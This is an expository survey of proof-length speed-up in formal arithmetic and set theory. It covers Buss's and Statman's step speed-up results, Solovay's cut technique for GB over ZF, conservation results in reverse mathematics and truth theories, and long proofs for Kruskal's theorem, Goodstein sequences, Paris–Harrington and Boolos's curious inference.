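Kreisel's conjecture would be false if PA could prove every true equation S^n(0) × S^m(0) = S^(nm)(0) in a fixed number of steps, as it can for sums. By a theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, every checkable property of n is equivalent to the existence of whole numbers that solve a certain polynomial equation containing n. To prove that n has the property, one could name a solution and work out both sides of the equation. This takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications,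 so every true case would have a proof with a fixed number of steps. PA could therefore prove every case of "n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1" in a fixed number of steps, but it cannot prove the generalisation, Con(PA), as the conjecture would require.

### Buss's proof of Gödel's claim

The same difficulty affects the bounded consistency statements. Parikh used his theorem to show, as a corollary, that the sentences Con_PA(n) need more and more steps in PA. In the usual language, the same argument would need Kreisel's conjecture in place of his theorem. If products had proofs with a fixed number of steps, so would all the sentences Con_PA(n), and PA + Con(PA) would save only a constant number of steps on them. Buss remarks in the 2021 talk *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that using these sentences "does not seem to work".

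Buss's 1994 proof instead uses sentences about how many steps their own proofs need. Let φ_j be the sentence "This sentence has no proof of at most j steps in arithmetic of order i".

- Order i has no proof of φ_j with at most j steps. As with Φ, such a proof would make the theory inconsistent.
- Order i does prove φ_j. It cannot check the infinitely many candidate proofs one by one, but for PA the limit on depth offers a way around this. If φ_j had a proof of at most j steps, it would have one that uses only formulas up to a certain depth. PA can show that conclusions of such proofs are true, so φ_j would be true and would have no such proof after all.
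- Order i + 1 proves every φ_j in at most k steps, for a single number k.

Buss uses the theorem about polynomial equations to obtain the constant k and to write the sentences φ_j in Π1 form, as statements that certain equations have no solution. A single constant can work for all the sentences because they can share one form and differ only in their numerals, so one general proof covers them all.

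A fast way to multiply would not give short proofs of φ_j in order i, because φ_j is about infinitely many proofs and no finite calculation settles it directly. The general proof needs only the consistency of order i, just like the proof of Φ from Con(PA). So PA + Con(PA) also has unbounded step speed-up over PA in the usual language, whether or not Kreisel's conjecture is true.

*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* contains a second proof that doesn't use self-reference and loosely follows a method of Richard Statman's. Both proofs cover a wider class of systems, including ones in which every tautology is an axiom.

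### Any undecided sentence

Statman's method comes from a theorem about arbitrary new axioms, which is the counterpart for steps of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem. Let T be a theory with finitely many schemes, and let α be a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Statman (1981), in *Speed-up by theories with infinite models*, showed that T + α has unbounded step speed-up over T if T + not-α has an infinite model, meaning an interpretation with infinitely many objects in which all the axioms of T + not-α are true. This condition always holds when T contains Q, because theories that contain Q have only infinite models.

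The sentences with the shorter proofs are instances of tautologies. For an example, let E_n be the sentence

α or not not … not 0 = 0,

with 2n negations. In T + α it has a three-line proof: α, then "if α, then E_n", then E_n.

In T, the number of steps must grow with n. Suppose k steps were enough for every n. Krajíček's argument about depth shows that each k-step proof comes from a template of limited depth with variables for formulas. When n is large, the template for E_n contains only the outer negations, and a variable stands for the rest. Replacing this variable with 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, whichever makes the second half of the sentence false, would give a T-proof of the disjunction of α and a sentence that T refutes. T would then prove α, which it does not.

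The saving is unbounded in steps but small in symbols. T can prove E_n by starting from 0 = 0 and adding two negations at a time. This takes a number of lines proportional to n, each with at most a constant multiple of n symbols, so the whole proof has on the order of n² symbols. The three-line proof in T + α has on the order of n symbols, since it has to contain E_n. As with the theorem for symbols, α can be false.

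Even this speed-up depends on the rules of logic. Baaz and Zach (1994) study a scheme for replacing a formula with an equivalent one inside a larger formula: if A and B are equivalent, then so are C(A) and C(B). With this scheme, one can evaluate complicated propositional expressions in a bounded number of steps, so a long string of negations is no longer an obstacle. The scheme falls outside Krajíček's definition of a schematic system because C takes a formula, not a term, as its argument.

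### Choosing a measure

No good lower bound is known for the consistency statement that counts steps, "no proof in T of at most n steps ends in a contradiction". Buss notes that Pudlák's upper bound carries over, so T has a proof of this statement whose length in symbols is at most a fixed power of n. Buss asks how many steps such a proof needs when T is PA or one of several weaker theories, and whether the number is at least n^ε for some ε > 0, as Friedman and Pudlák showed for symbols. The answer can depend on the choice of axioms, because Buss points out that the bound can fail for a version of PA in which all true sums and products of numerals are axioms.

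Step length suits questions about the structure of proofs, such as how many separate inferences a theorem requires or whether a short argument must generalise. A lower bound on steps is also a lower bound on symbols. But a proof with few steps can still take a lot of storage and time to check, because a computer has to store and read every symbol in it.

The sum 10^100 + 10^100 shows how far the two measures can diverge. In the S…S0 notation, its proof has no more steps than the proof of 1 + 1 = 2, but the numerals are too long for anyone to write out. In binary notation, the proof has more steps because it works through the digits, but each addend has only 333 digits and a computer can check the result almost instantly.

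## Can a theory shorten proofs without proving anything new?

The reflection rule can shorten proofs without adding theorems, and so can new axioms. A theory S is a conservative extension of T if S contains T but proves no new sentence in T's language. Many extensions are conservative only for a limited class of sentences, such as the Π1 sentences.

Because S is conservative over T, T also proves each such sentence, but its proof may be much longer than the one in S, which can use lemmas that T cannot state. The speedup, measured in symbols, always has a computable bound, as it does for the reflection rule. In the known examples, it ranges from almost nothing to towers of exponentials and beyond.

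### Sets and classes

The classic example compares two versions of set theory. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which here includes the axiom of choice, has variables only for sets. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) adds variables for classes, which are collections of sets that may be too large to be sets themselves, such as the collection of all sets. Any condition that quantifies only over sets defines a class.

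GB proves exactly the same sentences about sets as ZF. To see why it proves no others, suppose ZF does not prove φ, a sentence about sets. Then φ is false in some model of ZF. If we add as classes all the collections that formulas about the model's sets define, we get a model of GB in which φ is still false, so GB does not prove φ either. This argument doesn't construct any ZF-proofs, so it doesn't show how long they are.

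GB therefore cannot prove Con(ZF). But it can prove something close to it, which is enough for a large speed-up.

### Consistency on a cut

A definable cut in a theory is a formula I(x) for which the theory proves three things:

- I(0).
- If I(x), then I(x + 1).
- If I(y) and x ≤ y, then I(x).

The theory can then prove each of I(0), I(1), I(2) and so on, but it may not be able to prove "for every x, I(x)" unless it has induction for I.

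Pudlák credits Robert Solovay with the key lemma, which states that GB has a cut I for which it proves

for every x, if I(x), then Con_ZF(x).

One such cut I(x) is "some class assigns the correct truth value to every formula about sets that has at most x symbols".

1. I(0) holds because there is nothing to assign. The truth value of a longer formula depends on those of its parts, so we can use the class for x to define a class for x + 1. This definition quantifies only over sets, so GB proves that the new class exists.
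2. If I(x), every formula in a ZF-proof of at most x symbols has a truth value. The axioms of ZF are true and the rules preserve truth, so every line of the proof is true. Such a proof therefore cannot end in 0 = 1.

GB has induction for conditions that define classes, which is enough for step 2. But I(x) begins with "some class", and GB has no induction for formulas that quantify over classes. If it did, GB would prove I(x) for every x and therefore Con(ZF), so it would not be conservative over ZF.

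### Reaching a tower in n steps

Let t(n) again be a tower of n twos, with t(0) = 1. To prove Con_ZF(t(n)), GB only needs to prove I(t(n)). Counting up from I(0) would take t(n) steps, but Solovay found a shortcut that uses smaller cuts:

1. Let J(x) be "for every z, if I(z), then I(z + x)". If J(x) and J(y) hold, then I(z) implies I(z + x), which implies I(z + x + y). So J is closed under addition.
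2. Let I₁(x) be J(2^x). I₁(0) holds because J(1) does. I₁(x) implies I₁(x + 1) because 2^(x+1) = 2^x + 2^x and J is closed under addition.
3. If I₁(x), then J(2^x), and taking z = 0 gives I(2^x).
4. Construct I₂ from I₁ in the same way, then I₃ from I₂, and so on up to I_n.

If a number x is in one cut, then 2^x is in the cut before it. GB proves I_n(1), so working back through the cuts gives 2, then 4, 16 and 65,536, and after n steps GB proves I(t(n)).

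The formulas must also stay short. The previous cut appears twice in each cut's definition, so writing I_n out in full would take 2^n copies of I. Solovay avoided this by rewriting each definition so that the previous cut appears only once. For example, "P(a) and P(b)" is equivalent to "for every x, if x = a or x = b, then P(x)". This rewriting does not work directly for "if I(z), then I(z + x)", because one occurrence of I is in the hypothesis and the other is in the conclusion. Solovay therefore used formulas of the form "the truth value of P(x) is v", which can express both the truth and the falsity of P(x) without a negation.

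With these short formulas, the GB-proof of Con_ZF(t(n)) has length polynomial in n, and Pudlák reports that a more careful count gives a constant multiple of n². By the lower bound for bounded consistency statements, every ZF-proof of the same statement has at least t(n)^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. Increasing n from 5 to 6 raises the n² in the GB bound from 25 to 36, but adds another level of exponentiation to t(n).

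If a GB-proof has length m, the shortest ZF-proof of the same theorem can be as long as an exponential tower whose height is a constant times the square root of m. Solovay proved in 1990 that it is never longer than such a tower with a larger constant. Quadrupling the length of the GB-proof can therefore double the height of the tower, but can't do much more. By contrast, no computable function bounds the speed-up of ZF + Con(ZF) over ZF.

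### Cut elimination

The cut rule lets a proof use lemmas and is unrelated to definable cuts. Gentzen's method eliminates the rule from proofs in pure logic, and every formula in the resulting proof is part of the sentence proved, apart from changes to the terms. Such methods can show that an extension is conservative by removing lemmas that use the new vocabulary.

How much a proof grows when its lemmas are removed depends on how deeply the lemmas' connectives and quantifiers are nested. For a proof of depth d, the new length can be a tower of exponentials whose height is a constant times d. If a sentence of fixed size has a proof of m symbols, it has a proof whose depth is at most a constant times the square root of m. Removing the lemmas from that proof gives a tower of the same height as in the comparison of GB and ZF.

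Pudlák uses the same sequence of shrinking cuts to show that a tower is sometimes unavoidable. The example has a few axioms about 0, successor, addition and powers of two, and two axioms about an unspecified property I, namely I(0) and "if I(x), then I(x + 1)". The goal is to prove I(t(n)).

- With lemmas about I₁, I₂ and so on, the proof has a length polynomial in n.
- Without lemmas, the proof has at least t(n) lines, because it must use "if I(i), then I(i + 1)" separately for every i below t(n). If it skipped some i, we could interpret I(x) as "x is at most i". Every instance the proof uses would be true but its conclusion would be false.

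Pudlák observes that non-elementary speed-up seems typical when the only known proofs of conservativity use cut elimination or the closely related theorem of Herbrand.

### Numbers and sets of numbers

Reverse mathematics studies which axioms are needed to prove ordinary theorems, mostly using theories about numbers and sets of numbers. Several of these theories are conservative over weaker ones, at least for some class of sentences.

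| Weaker theory | Stronger theory | What the stronger theory adds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | ACA0 | every set of numbers that a formula of arithmetic can define | tower |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic | IΣ1 | induction for Σ1 formulas | non-elementary |
| IΣ1 | RCA0 | every set of numbers whose members a program can recognise | at most polynomial |
| RCA0 | WKL0 | an infinite path through every infinite tree of 0–1 strings | at most polynomial |

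ACA0 is related to PA as GB is to ZF. Pakhomov and Daoud credit Pudlák with the speed-ups for both pairs, which have the same magnitude and come from the same method.

Ignjatović (1990) proved the result about IΣ1 in *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs*. The sentences with shorter proofs are equations between variable-free primitive recursive terms. Each one only states the result of a particular calculation, so primitive recursive arithmetic can prove it by carrying out the calculation, however long that takes.

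Ignjatović also showed that RCA0 has no significant speed-up over IΣ1. One can translate a proof in RCA0 line by line, replacing each set with a program that recognises its members. The single formula "program e accepts n" then expresses membership in all these sets. No formula of arithmetic expresses membership in all the sets of ACA0, because it would define truth for all of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

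WKL0 can prove many theorems of analysis, and its infinite paths need not be computable. Leo Harrington showed that it is nevertheless conservative over RCA0 for Π¹₁ sentences, which have the form "for every set X, A(X)", where A quantifies only over numbers. Harrington's argument adds infinite paths to a structure that satisfies RCA0, so it does not translate proofs. In 1996 Jeremy Avigad turned it into a translation. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, describe the general method:

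1. Define in the weaker theory what it means for a sentence to be "forced", which is roughly to hold in every extension of a certain kind.
2. Prove in the weaker theory that every axiom of the stronger theory is forced, and that the rules of logic preserve this.
3. Translate the given proof line by line into a proof that its conclusion is forced.
4. For sentences of the right class, prove that if they are forced, they are true.

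Unlike cut elimination, this method keeps the lemmas and only changes what they are about, so proofs grow at most polynomially.

### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, there is an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. In *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2020), Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama found that the theorem's effect on proof length depends on the theory to which we add it.

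Over RCA0 the savings are at most polynomial for Π3 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable condition holds". The proof measures finite sets by infinite ordinals. A set is ω-large if the number of its elements is greater than its smallest element, and ω², ω³ and so on describe increasingly large sets. Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama (2024) explain in *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* that the translation relies on the fact that every ω^(300n)-large set contains an ω^n-large subset whose pairs all have the same colour. The exponent increases only by a constant factor, which keeps the translated proofs short.

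Ramsey's theorem is conservative over a slightly stronger base theory for sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers. Le Houérou and colleagues asked in 2024 whether it could make proofs of these sentences exponentially shorter. Kołodziejczyk and Sun cite a 2026 paper by Le Houérou and Patey about a polynomial-time proof translation for these sentences.

Ramsey's theorem has a much greater effect over RCA0∗, a version of RCA0 that has an axiom for exponentiation but no induction for Σ1 properties. Let K(x) be "every infinite set of numbers has a subset with x elements". RCA0∗ proves K(0) and proves that K(x) implies K(x + 1), because an infinite set has a larger element to add. But it cannot prove that K(x) holds for every x, since that requires induction for a Σ1 property. K is therefore a cut, and it is closed under multiplication.

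Ramsey's theorem also makes K closed under exponentiation:

1. Suppose K(k) holds but K(m) does not, where m is about 2^(k/2). Then some infinite set A has no subset with m elements.
2. By a standard result in combinatorics, we can colour the pairs from m points so that no k points have all their pairs in one colour. Colour the pairs from A in this way.
3. By Ramsey's theorem, A has an infinite subset with pairs of only one colour. Since K(k) holds, this subset has k elements, which contradicts step 2.
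4. So K(k) implies K(2^(k/2)). Since K is closed under multiplication, we can start from 2k instead of k, which gives K(2^k).

This leads to a speed-up like that of GB over ZF. If K(t(k)) holds, RCA0∗ can prove that elementary arithmetic (EA) has no proof of a contradiction that avoids the cut rule and has at most t(k) symbols. Cut elimination then rules out ordinary proofs of a contradiction with at most k symbols. With Ramsey's theorem, the numbers k for which K(t(k)) holds form a cut, because t(k + 1) is 2 to the power t(k). RCA0∗ with Ramsey's theorem therefore proves EA consistent on a cut, and n smaller cuts give a short proof of Con_EA(t(n)). RCA0∗ alone has no such short proofs, because its speed-up over EA is at most polynomial for these sentences. In RCA0, K already contains every number, so Ramsey's theorem adds nothing to K.

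The same method distinguishes between weaker principles. The chain–antichain principle states that every infinite partial order has an infinite subset in which either any two elements are comparable or no two are. A partial order needs only about k² elements to guarantee such a subset of size k, so the principle does not make K closed under exponentiation. Katarzyna Kowalik proved that adding the principle to RCA0∗ shortens proofs at most polynomially.

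Ramsey's theorem splits into two parts. A colouring is stable if, for each number, all but finitely many of the pairs containing it have the same colour.

| Principle | Content | Speed-up over RCA0∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive part | every colouring is stable on some infinite set | tower |
| Stable part | every stable colouring has an infinite set with pairs of only one colour | at most polynomial |

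Kołodziejczyk and Sun proved both results. For the cohesive part, they colour pairs at random and show that if K were not closed under exponentiation, some colouring would not be stable on any infinite set. The stable part makes K closed under x^(log x), but this does not shorten proofs much, because RCA0∗ can already define a smaller cut closed under this function.

These results also show that the chain–antichain principle, which implies the cohesive part in RCA0, does not imply it in RCA0∗. If it did, the principle would bring a tower speed-up in RCA0∗ too.

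### Adding a truth predicate

The cut in GB used classes as partial definitions of truth. One can also add truth to PA directly, with a new predicate for "is a true sentence of arithmetic" and axioms such as these:

- "Not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true.
- "φ and ψ" is true if and only if both φ and ψ are true.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

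The theory CT⁻ has these axioms but no induction for formulas that contain the new predicate. Krajewski, Kotlarski and Lachlan proved that it is conservative over PA. In *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019), Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło showed that its speed-up over PA is at most polynomial, which solved a problem Enayat had posed in 2012. They obtained the same bound for the theory FS⁻.

By contrast, Martin Fischer showed that adding the same truth axioms to a finitely axiomatized theory gives a superexponential speed-up. To see why the results differ, let I(x) be "every line of every proof with at most x symbols is true". For I to be a cut, the truth theory must prove that all the axioms of the original theory are true. If there are finitely many axioms, it can prove this one axiom at a time. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and although CT⁻ proves that each of them is true, it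 does not prove the single sentence "every induction axiom is true".

| Added to PA | Conservative over PA? | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The truth axioms of CT⁻ | yes | at most polynomial |
| Also "every induction axiom of PA is true" | yes | tower |
| Also induction for formulas about truth | no, since it proves Con(PA) | beyond every computable function |

Enayat and colleagues also credit Fischer with showing that a truth theory can be conservative over PA and still have superexponential speed-up over it. A truth predicate therefore does not shorten proofs much by itself. The large savings come from being able to express and prove, as a single statement, that all the axioms are true.

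### Two sets of axioms for the same theory

A change of axioms can shorten proofs without adding new vocabulary or new theorems. Pakhomov and Daoud proved double exponential speed-ups for the theory of addition and the algebra of the real numbers, in each case by comparing two sets of axioms with the same theorems.

In the case of addition, the set without induction has a separate axiom for each prime p, which states that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, … or p − 1 when divided by p. Consider the sentence

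every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every y from 1 to 2^(2^n).

The language has no multiplication sign, so the sentence must define multiplication by numbers up to this bound. Every such number has the form ab + c, where a, b and c are at most 2^(2^(n−1)), so we can define multiplication for n from multiplication for n − 1. Solovay's method for repeated definitions keeps the formula's length polynomial in n.

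With induction, the proof is short. When x increases by 1, either the remainder increases by 1, or it returns to 0 and the quotient increases by 1.

With the axioms about remainders, every proof of the sentence must include the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2^n − 1). Pakhomov and Daoud show this by adding infinitely large numbers to the natural numbers. For any prime p, they construct a structure in which division with remainder works for all smaller primes, but some infinite number X cannot be divided by p with a remainder. There is always a prime between 2^(2^n − 1) and 2^(2^n), and the axioms for primes below it cannot prove the sentence. For n = 5, every proof contains an axiom with more than 2 billion symbols.

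For the real numbers, one set of axioms states that every non-empty set definable by a formula has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound. Another states that every polynomial of odd degree has a root, with a separate axiom for each degree. The first set gives a shorter proof that 2 has a yth root for every whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n), because the least upper bound of the numbers whose yth power is at most 2 is a yth root of 2. With the second set, every proof needs the axiom for some degree above 2^(2^n − 1), because for a suitable prime p there is a field in which every polynomial of odd degree below p has a root but 2 has no pth root.

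These savings come from the length of individual axioms, not from using a sequence of cuts, and their upper limit is much lower than for GB over ZF. For addition, the speed-up is at most triple exponential. Pakhomov and Daoud conjecture that a fixed number of exponentials also bounds the speed-up for the real numbers.

### A conservation theorem with no good bound

In *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, Pakhomov (2026) proves that adding this form of reflection to WKL₀ yields no new Π¹₁ theorems. How much it shortens proofs is unknown. Lévy–Montague reflection comes from set theory and is not about provability. In Pakhomov's version, for each formula φ, every set belongs to a countable collection Y of sets, coded by a single set, such that φ has the same truth value whether its quantified set variables range over all sets or only over Y. This holds for all numbers and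 all members of Y used as parameters in φ.

WKL0 with this principle added proves no Π¹₁ sentences that RCA0 doesn't already prove. The principle does let WKL0 prove new sentences of the form "there is a set X such that A(X)", where A quantifies only over numbers. The proof of the Π¹₁ result starts with a countable structure that satisfies RCA0 and adds sets to it in uncountably many stages. Each stage includes a set that codes all the sets of the stage before.

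This construction does not translate proofs. Pakhomov shows that primitive recursive arithmetic proves the conservation theorem if we add an axiom stating that full second-order arithmetic proves only true Σ1 sentences. The speedup is therefore bounded by some function that this extended theory proves total, but such functions can grow far faster than a tower of exponentials. Pakhomov leaves open whether some primitive recursive function bounds the speedup.

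WKL0 is a hopeful precedent, since its original conservation proof also used structures and Avigad later found a polynomial translation. But some extensions shorten proofs enormously without proving any new sentences about numbers alone. One example adds full second-order logic to Robinson arithmetic Q, providing a set for every formula, including formulas that quantify over sets. The extended theory can reproduce full second-order arithmetic on a definable cut, so it has fairly short proofs that certain very long computations halt. In Q, a proof that a program halts is at least as long as the computation, up to a primitive recursive function. The speed-up therefore exceeds every computable function that full second-order arithmetic proves total.

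## Do theorems of ordinary mathematics get shorter proofs in stronger theories?

Most of the sentences with large speed-ups so far are about proofs, or are disjunctions built around the new axiom. Instances of some theorems of combinatorics also have large speed-ups, though they don't mention proofs. These theorems have the form "for every k there is an n such that …", where a computer can check the condition for any given k and n. PA cannot prove the general statement, but it proves the instance for each k, because each instance is a true Σ1 sentence. A stronger theory that proves the general statement gets every instance by one substitution, while some instances have only enormous proofs in PA.

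### Why a large number needs a long proof

A number that has the property described in a Σ1 sentence is called a witness. A short proof can only guarantee witnesses up to a certain size. Freund (2017), in *Proof lengths for instances of the Paris–Harrington principle*, gives the argument in a general form:

1. Let S be a sound theory that proves "if T proves a Σ1 sentence, then the sentence is true".
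2. S then proves that there is a program that takes any T-proof of such a sentence and finds a witness. The program computes a function that S proves total.
3. If the least witness is larger than this function allows for a proof of a given length, the sentence has no T-proof of that length.

In *Finite Phase Transitions*, Friedman measures the strength of a theory T by its "proof theoretic integer", the least number n such that every Σ1 sentence with a T-proof of at most 10,000 symbols has a witness below n. If a Σ1 sentence has no witness below n, any proof of it in T must be longer than 10,000 symbols.

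### Kruskal's tree theorem

A rooted tree has one vertex at the bottom, and every other vertex branches off from one below it. One tree embeds in another if we can match each of its vertices with a different vertex of the other tree so that branching points correspond. For example, a root with three leaves does not embed in a tree whose root has two children, one of which has two children of its own. Both trees have three leaves, but in the second tree two of them branch off from a child of the root.

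Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. Friedman (2006), in *a very exciting claim 1*, gives a finite form:

for every k there is an n such that, for any trees T₁, …, Tₙ where Tᵢ has at most i + k vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

This follows from Kruskal's theorem. If no n worked for some k, there would be arbitrarily long sequences in which no tree embeds in a later one. Since there are only finitely many trees of each size, Kőnig's lemma would then give an infinite sequence of the same kind, contradicting Kruskal's theorem.

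The instance with k = 10 has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, which proves Kruskal's theorem and then applies the argument above. PA can also prove this instance by checking every sequence of a sufficient length, but Friedman found that every PA-proof of it has at least t(1000) symbols, where t(n) is again a tower of n twos.

The published evidence is better for a version with labels. Friedman (1998), in *Predicatively Unfeasible Integers*, recalls claiming that n is gigantic even for k = 11, but not publishing a specific result. In 1985 Rick Smith published one of Friedman's arguments for trees whose vertices have labels from 1 to 6, where Tᵢ has at most i vertices and embeddings must preserve the labels. The bound of t(1000) symbols holds there even for ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI, a theory of numbers and sets that is far stronger than PA. Friedman (2006), in *Clarification of Smith Article*,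 corrects some details and sketches the proof:

1. Suppose that the sentence has a proof with code x. From this proof, one can extract a descending sequence of p ordinals, where p is at least as large as some witness n. The description of the i-th ordinal has size at most 2^(1000x) + i.
2. Trees with labels 1 and 2 can represent these ordinals in such a way that no tree embeds in a later one. But the i-th tree may have 2^(1000x) + i vertices, and the sentence allows only i.
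3. A preliminary sequence of t(1008) trees makes room for them. Each of these trees uses at least one of the labels 3 to 6, so it cannot embed in any tree from step 2.
4. If x is at most t(1006), then 2^(1000x) is less than t(1008), so the trees from step 2 are small enough to come after the preliminary ones. The combined sequence has more than n trees and none embeds in a later one, so n is not a witness after all.

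So x is greater than t(1006), which means that the proof has at least t(1000) symbols.

Most of the preliminary trees consist of a root with two chains. The left chain starts with 1,008 vertices, which leaves room for 23 on the right. Labelling these 23 with 1s and 2s gives about 2^23 different trees. Friedman then shortens the left chain by one vertex. By then the sequence allows trees with millions of vertices, so the right chain can be millions long, which gives at least 2^(2^23) more trees. Each further vertex removed from the left chain adds another exponential.

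In *Sigma01/optimal/size*, Friedman (2006) gets the same bound with only three labels. TREE(3) is the length of the longest sequence of such trees without an embedding. It exceeds the running time of every program whose halting ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI can prove in at most t(1000) symbols.

Without labels, the numbers suddenly go from manageable to unmanageable. The values in the table come from *A Lower Bound for Kruskal's Weak Tree Function* (Giroux, 2026). Giroux credits the last one to Takayuki Kihara.

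| Vertices allowed in the i-th tree | Longest sequence with no embedding |
|---|---|
| i + 1 | 2 |
| i + 2 | 5 |
| i + 3 | at least 844,424,930,131,960 |
| i + 4 | more than F_ε0(G), where G is Graham's number |

Graham's number, an upper bound from combinatorics, is far larger than t(1000). Friedman (2006), in *Integer Thresholds in FFF*, had guessed that the third value was well under 100, which shows how unreliable intuition is here. Friedman stated that for i + 4 vertices, every PA-proof has at least A(10) symbols, where A is a version of Ackermann's function. ACA, which is ACA0 with induction for every formula of its language, needs at most 10,000 symbols. Kihara's 2020 result supports the claim about PA. A PA-proof of m symbols guarantees witnesses only up to roughly F_ε0(m), so PA should need around G symbols, more than A(10).

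### Goodstein sequences and hydras

To start a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. Kirby and Paris (1982) use the example

266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2.

Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number, 3^(3^(3+1)) + 3^(3+1) + 2, or about 10^38. Replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 then gives about 10^616. The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 also reaches 0, but Taylor (2014) gives the number of steps as 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3, which has more than 121 million digits.

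Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base with the infinite ordinal ω turns 266 into ω^(ω^(ω+1)) + ω^(ω+1) + ω. Changing the base doesn't affect this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A descending sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the numbers must reach 0.

The ordinals in this argument can be anywhere below ε0. PA has induction up to each of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but not up to their limit ε0. Kirby and Paris proved that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Rathjen's *Goodstein revisited* (2014) gives an elementary proof of this. It shows in PA that any primitive recursive infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0 would yield a Goodstein sequence that never ends. If PA proved Goodstein's theorem, it would therefore prove that no such descending sequence exists. PA cannot prove this, because it would imply Con(PA).

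For a starting value below t(n), a proof in PA needs induction only up to a tower of n ωs. Gentzen's method derives induction up to each level of the tower from induction up to the level below. To prove by induction that a property P holds for all ordinals below ω^a, one uses induction up to the ordinal a on a new property of x: "for every b, if P holds for all ordinals below b, it holds for all ordinals below b + ω^x". The new property contains more quantifiers than P, so each additional level requires induction for a more complicated formula.

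Limiting the quantifiers allowed in induction has a large effect on proof size. Let IΣn be the part of PA with induction only for formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". Freund shows that IΣ(n+1) has proofs of "F_ε0(n) exists" whose size is at most a primitive recursive function of n, while IΣn has no short proofs of these sentences. A simplified kind of Goodstein sequence leaves the exponents as ordinary numbers. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) proves that IΣ1 cannot show that all these sequences end.

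With full induction, PA's proofs for particular starting values are not especially long. The numeral for t(n) has about t(n − 1) binary digits, whereas a proof by Gentzen's method has at most exponentially many symbols in n. The proof is much longer than the sentence only when the sentence describes its starting value briefly, such as "a tower of t(100) twos". The large savings for Con_PA(f(n)) also came from describing a large number briefly. Kruskal's theorem differs because its witnesses grow so much faster than F_ε0 that PA has no proof of practical length even for k = 10.

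Kirby and Paris also describe a game in which Hercules fights a hydra, a rooted tree whose leaves are its heads. He cuts off one head in each round. Unless that head grew directly from the root, the hydra then grows n copies of the damaged part in round n, attached two levels below the lost head. Hercules always wins, whatever order he cuts the heads in, and the proof again assigns the trees descending ordinals below ε0. PA can prove this for a particular hydra and a fixed way of choosing heads, but taller hydras require induction for formulas with more quantifiers.

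### The Paris–Harrington principle

The Paris–Harrington principle concerns colourings of all the subsets of {0, …, N − 1} that have n elements. It states that for all k, m and n there is an N such that, for every colouring with k colours, some subset H meets three conditions:

- All n-element subsets of H have the same colour.
- H has at least m elements.
- H has at least as many elements as its smallest member.

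The last condition is what makes N so large.

For each n ≥ 2 and any number of colours, IΣ(n−1) has a natural proof that a suitable N exists. With one level less induction, IΣ(n−2) still proves every instance for particular k, m and n. But Freund shows that there is an elementary function e such that, for all large enough n, every IΣ(n−2)-proof of the instance with e(n) colours and m = n + 1 has a code of at least F_ε0(n − 3). A similar bound holds for IΣ(n−3) with only eight colours.

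The general argument about witnesses works for one theory at a time, but this result involves a different theory for each n. Freund therefore defines "slow" proofs in PA, which count as drastically longer when they use more complicated induction axioms, so that a single definition of length covers all the levels.

Krajíček's linear bounds on the number of steps in full PA apply to cases that cover every m and every number of colours at once. These cases are not Σ1 sentences, and a theory with too little induction does not prove them at all. Both results show that the extra induction matters, but the proofs in full PA need only a modest number of steps.

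Freund's theorem applies only to "sufficiently large" n, and Freund concedes that the first such n might be too large to matter in practice. Friedman's bounds are about individual sentences, but they depend on the exact proof system and are hard to verify in full detail.

Freund also argues that the IΣ(n−2)-proofs cannot follow a natural idea. If one idea produced the proofs for every n, elementary reasoning should be enough to show that the idea works. But elementary reasoning is not enough to show that functions growing this fast have a value for every input.

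### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example from pure logic. In the notation of Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, it has five premises, which hold for all x and y:

1. F(x, e) = s(e)
2. F(e, s(y)) = s(s(F(e, y)))
3. F(s(x), s(y)) = F(x, F(s(x), y))
4. D(e)
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(F(ssss(e), ssss(e))). If e stands for 1 and s for "the next number", this is a statement about F(5, 5). F(1, y) is 2y, F(2, y) is 2^y, and F(3, y) is t(y), a tower of y twos. F(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and F(5, 5) is vastly larger.

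A first-order proof without lemmas has to apply premise 5 about F(5, 5) times. Lemmas can shorten the proof, but removing them lengthens a proof by at most a tower of exponentials, so a proof with lemmas is still far too long to write. Boolos's lower bound on proof length in an ordinary first-order system was a tower of 65,536 twos.

Second-order logic has a proof of a page or two:

1. Let N be the collection of objects that belong to every set that contains e and is closed under s.
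2. Let A be the set of all x such that F(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Premises 1 and 2 show that e is in A, by induction on y.
3. If x is in A, then so is s(x), by premises 1 and 3 and another induction on y.
4. So ssss(e) is in A. It is also in N, so F(ssss(e), ssss(e)) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form a set that contains e and is closed under s. Everything in N therefore has property D.

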